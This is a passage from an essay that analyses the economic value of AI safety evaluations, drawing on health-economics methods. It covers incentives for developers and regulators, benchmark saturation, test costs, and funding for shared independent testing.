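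Regulators can have skewed incentives too. The public may blame an official for a disaster but never notice the useful work that unnecessary safeguards prevented. An official who counted only a tenth of the $100m gain would want odds of at least 300 to 1 against danger before allowing standard safeguards. A clear result from the quick test gives odds of only 152 to 1, so the test would be worthless to this official, as it is to the developer who bears too little of the loss.

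Governments could also pay for tests. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the money on safety research. In the release example, a subsidy for the quick test would change the outcome only if the developer bore between about 14% and 17% of the loss, because a developer bearing less would ignore the result and one bearing more would buy the test anyway.

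Public money may do more good by making testers independent. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers have often chosen and paid their own outside assessors and set the scope of the work, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. If a developer could turn a third of the quick test's flags into clear results, the test would clear 40% of dangerous models instead of 10%, and its value to society would fall from $61m to $22m. The paper lists proposals including public or pooled funding for audits, a regulator that assigns assessors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

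### Tests that let people trust each other

So far we have assumed that the developer has already built the model and the test only reveals what it is like. Testing can also change what developers build. Suppose a hospital offers $10m for an AI system. A careful system costs the developer $6m to build and leaves the hospital $5m better off after paying. A careless one costs $3m to build and leaves the hospital $20m worse off, but the hospital cannot tell which it has bought until the harm occurs. The developer would earn $4m from the careful system and $7m from the careless one. The hospital therefore expects the developer to build the careless system, so it buys nothing.

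Now suppose the hospital tests the system before paying, with a test that flags 90% of careless systems and no careful ones. A careless developer would collect the $10m only a tenth of the time and would lose $2m on average. The developer therefore builds carefully, and every system passes. Without the test there would be no sale, and the hospital and the developer would lose $9m between them. An analyst who looked only at the purchase would miss this benefit, because they would put the chance of a careless system at zero and conclude that the test had an EVSI of zero. To count the benefit, the analyst has to compare everything that would happen with and without testing, including what the developer would build.

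The right amount of testing also depends on different things here. It falls if the test is more accurate and rises if careless work saves the developer more. In this case, the hospital needs to test only slightly more than a third of the systems to make careful work more profitable, provided that the developer cannot predict which ones.

The arrangement works only if the hospital will run the tests and reject systems that fail. Once the hospital trusts the developer, it has a reason to skip the tests and save their cost, and a developer who expects this will be less careful. A contract or law that requires testing can remove that temptation, though an official who sees that every system has passed might think the requirement pointless.

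Evaluations can help rival developers cooperate in much the same way. Suppose the developer that bears $150m of the loss would give up $100m if it alone added safeguards, but only $30m if rivals with similar models did the same, because fewer customers would leave. If the rivals took part, it should add safeguards when the chance of danger is above 17% instead of 40%, and a flag from either test would change its choice. Each company would accept a joint agreement only if it could check that the others were keeping to it, so they would need a tester they all trusted.

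## How many decisions does one evaluation inform, and what does it cost?

A tester that several companies trust could use the same test on all their models, which would spread the cost of developing it over many releases. Health economists similarly multiply a clinical trial's value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment the trial could change.

### Counting the patients

The number of patients depends on how many need treatment each year, how many years the decision will matter, and the discount rate, which gives less weight to later benefits. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, adds them up like this:

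patients counted = P₀ + P₁ / (1 + r) + P₂ / (1 + r)² + …

P₀ is the number of patients this year, P₁ the number next year, and r the discount rate, which is usually 3.5% in Britain. The sum stops when the analyst expects the decision to become obsolete, perhaps because a better treatment has arrived or the price has changed. With 1,000 patients a year, the sum is about 4,700 over five years, 8,600 over ten and 24,300 over fifty.

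The number of years is called the time horizon, and analysts choose widely different ones. Vervaart gives 5 to 15 years as the usual range. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Direct-Acting Antivirals for Treatment of Chronic Hepatitis C* used five years, the assumed lifespan of the drugs. For the aneurysm device, Ciani and colleagues used ten, to allow for obsolescence and rival products. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, used fifty. At a 3.5% discount rate, moving from five years to fifty makes the estimated value of the same study about five times as high.

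The choice of time horizon can decide whether a trial seems worth funding. Miners, Harris and colleagues (2012), in *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, calculated the most that a further trial of dieting software could be worth in the UK, where 308,000 people become obese each year. Over ten years, the maximum was £37m if a QALY is worth £20,000 and £170m if a QALY is worth £30,000. Over two years, it was £8m and £36m. At £20,000 per QALY, a £20m trial might be worthwhile over ten years but could not be over two.

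Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, call such horizons "seemingly arbitrary". A horizon stands in for changes in technology, prices and evidence whose timing is unknown, and they recommend modelling those changes directly. In their model, the value of information about the whole decision can rise or fall over time, since a price cut, for example, might make a settled choice close again. However, the value of information about what present research can measure tends to fall.

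### Counting the releases

A drug trial keeps its value for years because next year's patients will take the same drug. A result about an AI model loses most of its value when the developer replaces the model, but the developer can run the same test on the replacement. A value-of-information analysis of an AI test would therefore count the releases the test will inform instead of patients.

This count leaves out some uses, such as when developers test unfinished models during training. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, describe Pythia, a set of 16 research models whose developers published 2,464 saved versions. Testing all of these versions might cost more than training the models did.

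The result of an expensive test on today's best model can also help predict what cheaper models will be able to do next year. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. If a model can do something dangerous today with $9,000 of computing, a year from now a criminal might be able to do it for $1,000 or less.

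A test loses its value when evaluators can predict its results. The developer learns nothing from another run if every new model scores 98%, or if the model learned the answers in training.

### How long do AI tests stay informative?

The best evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), in which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks. They consider a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models shrinks relative to the statistical error. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which they class as high saturation. The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

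These percentages depend heavily on how the study counts questions. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, so a 900-question test counts as 30. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the index is then 0.80, which is high. With all 900 questions counted, it would be about 0.001, in the lowest category. Some discount is reasonable because questions overlap, but when the researchers counted every question, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the study is better evidence of which tests wear out sooner than of how many have worn out.

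Among benchmarks of similar age, those with more questions and those written by experts were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help.

A saturated test, on which the best models all score about the same, can still inform a release decision. Suppose a score above 60% indicates danger. If the five best models all score 40%, the test shows that they are below the danger level. If their scores instead range from 75% to 95%, the test is unsaturated, but the developer can already guess that the next model will score above 60%, so running the test would have almost no value for the decision.

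METR's recent experience suggests that tests of long tasks can stop being useful very quickly. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human expert work, before a model's success rate drops to half. It calls this length the model's time horizon, which is unrelated to the horizon of a drug study. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR then added longer ones, but its *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger set as nearly saturated. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

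The choice of statistical analysis also affects results more as models approach the limit of a test. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% but changed those for earlier models less.

A replacement may not last either. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher wrote that another set of tasks, MirrorCode, seemed to have become partly saturated while METR and the research group Epoch were still developing it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier can rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models. In the release example, a test that can no longer clear any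 model is worth nothing, because the developer will add safeguards whatever the result.

Evaluators can keep a test useful for longer by adding harder questions, rotating hidden ones and deciding in advance when to retire it, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to keep results comparable when the questions change. They rate each question on 18 scales that have no upper limit, including one for how much logical reasoning it requires. With 15 language models and 63 tasks, these ratings predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives they tried. The scales stay useful only if evaluators keep writing questions hard enough for new models.

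### Building a test and running it

Building a test of long tasks often costs more than running it. METR researcher David Rein estimated in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that paying people to attempt METR's main set of tasks had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost even more. Longer tasks also need rarer specialists, who charge more and fail more often. The LessWrong essay estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1m, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

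The price also depends on the level of reliability the evaluator wants to measure. METR (2026) estimates that finding the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

METR is looking for cheaper substitutes for the human attempts. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions using AI to estimate how long a task would take a person, and using records of work people have already done.

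Ghosh and colleagues collected the costs of running existing tests, mostly for computing.

| Test | What the price covers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One AI agent attempting 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent attempting a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent entering 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
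| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models taking nine tests once each | About $40,000 |
| The same, with eight runs of everything | | About $320,000 |

Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary from run to run. On one test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time on all of eight runs. Evaluators can shorten question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. The best published method for agents shortens tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, though a stopping rule like Pilditch's can also reduce the number of repeats.

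Spending more does not guarantee a better measurement. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 to run and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6%. An evaluator who ran only the first agent would have underestimated what AI could do.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. Rein's interviewer guessed that the human attempts still cost less than the salaries of the people working on the project, but neither gave a figure. Cottier thinks evaluating new abilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year.

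In both fields, an evaluation is worth less the longer it takes. The longer a trial runs, the fewer patients remain who can benefit from its result. Vervaart's example is a drug combination for kidney cancer that NICE appraised when only 18% of the trial's 861 patients had died. With 277 new patients a month and a horizon of 90 months, the best plan was to approve the drugs at once and reconsider after 18 more months of follow-up. The new data would change practice about 21 months into the horizon, too late for almost a quarter of the patients. If withdrawing approval took six months longer than Vervaart assumed, it would be better to wait for the data before approving. For AI, a slow evaluation postpones the release or, as Pilditch points out, leaves less time for fixing problems and deliberating. Models also improve while a test is being built, which shortens the test's useful life.

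### Spreading the cost over several releases

In the release example, the thorough test was worth $17m more than the quick one and cost $4m more to run. Suppose the developer first has to spend $30m building the thorough test, and that using it causes no delay.

| Releases tested | Building cost | Running cost | Extra value | Net gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30m | $4m | $17m | −$17m |
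| 2 | $30m | $8m | $34m | −$4m |
| 3 | $30m | $12m | $51m | $9m |
| 5 | $30m | $20m | $85m | $35m |

The developer should build the test only if it expects to use it at least three times. Discounting has little effect over such short periods. With a release every six months and a discount rate of 3.5% a year, it reduces the gain over three releases from $9m to $8.3m.

The developer cannot know in advance how many releases the test will last. Suppose it works for the first release, and after each release there is a 50% chance that it stops being useful. It will then last two releases on average, and the expected loss is $4m. If the chance is 40%, it will last 2.5 releases on average, and the expected gain is $2.5m. But if there is also a one-in-four chance that the test will be saturated before anyone uses it, as nearly happened to MirrorCode, the expected result is a loss of about $5.6m.

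A test may also lose value gradually. If its extra value fell from $17m to $12m to $7m over three releases, it would bring in $24m after running costs, less than the $30m it cost to build. On the fourth release it would add $2m and cost $4m to run, so the developer should retire it.

Once the test exists, however, the developer has already spent the $30m and should run the test on any release where doing so adds more than $4m in value. Vervaart treats drug trials the same way. Extending a trial already under way involves mostly running costs, so it can be worthwhile even when starting the same trial from nothing would not be.

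The invented costs are much higher than the published ones. If a test this accurate cost $1m to build and $320,000 to run, it would gain the developer almost $16m on its first release. At those prices, accuracy would be a bigger obstacle than money, because no published test has a known sensitivity to real danger.

### Who should pay for a shared test?

Suppose three developers each have one similar model to release. A developer that built the test alone would lose $17m. If the three split the cost of building it, each would pay $10m for that and $4m to run the test, for a net gain of $3m. But if one developer built the test and let the others use it, each of the others would gain $13m, so all three have a reason to wait for someone else to build it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation infrastructure in general as a public good that everybody needs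 and nobody has enough incentive to build alone.

The incentive is even weaker when the developer would bear only part of the harm. A developer that bears 10% of the $3bn loss gains only $4.75m from the better test, or $0.75m after the running cost, and would need 40 releases to recover the $30m. A developer that bears 5% would never recover it, because its gain would be smaller than the running cost. Waiting for developers to form a club is therefore unlikely to produce enough good tests.

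In medicine, the company selling a treatment often pays for the evidence about it. The manufacturer of the kidney cancer drug was already paying for the trial's follow-up, so Vervaart counted only £100,000 as the cost to the NHS, for looking at the decision again. Developers could likewise pay for AI tests, since they create the risk and earn the profit. But the fee for each use should not include the cost of building the test. If a test cost $4m to run and the fee were $14m, to cover a third of the building cost as well, a developer that would gain $8m from the test would refuse it, even though the gain exceeds the running cost. It would be better to fund building through a levy on all large developers, whether or not they use the tests, and charge only the running cost for each use. An independent body should spend the money, so that developers do not choose who tests them.

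Sharing a test has drawbacks too. Each additional user makes the questions more likely to leak into training data, unless the independent body runs the test itself. And if every developer relies on the same test, they will all miss any danger it cannot detect.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. Sharing the results, and not just the test, reduces this duplicate spending. Batzner and colleagues have built a public repository for this purpose, with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. They estimate that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding tests of agents, which are more expensive.

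Other people can reuse a result only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. Two groups reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on the same benchmark because they used different testing software. In the repository, 98% of the entries do not identify the service that ran the model. A developer that finds such a score for a model it wants to use may have to pay to rerun the test.
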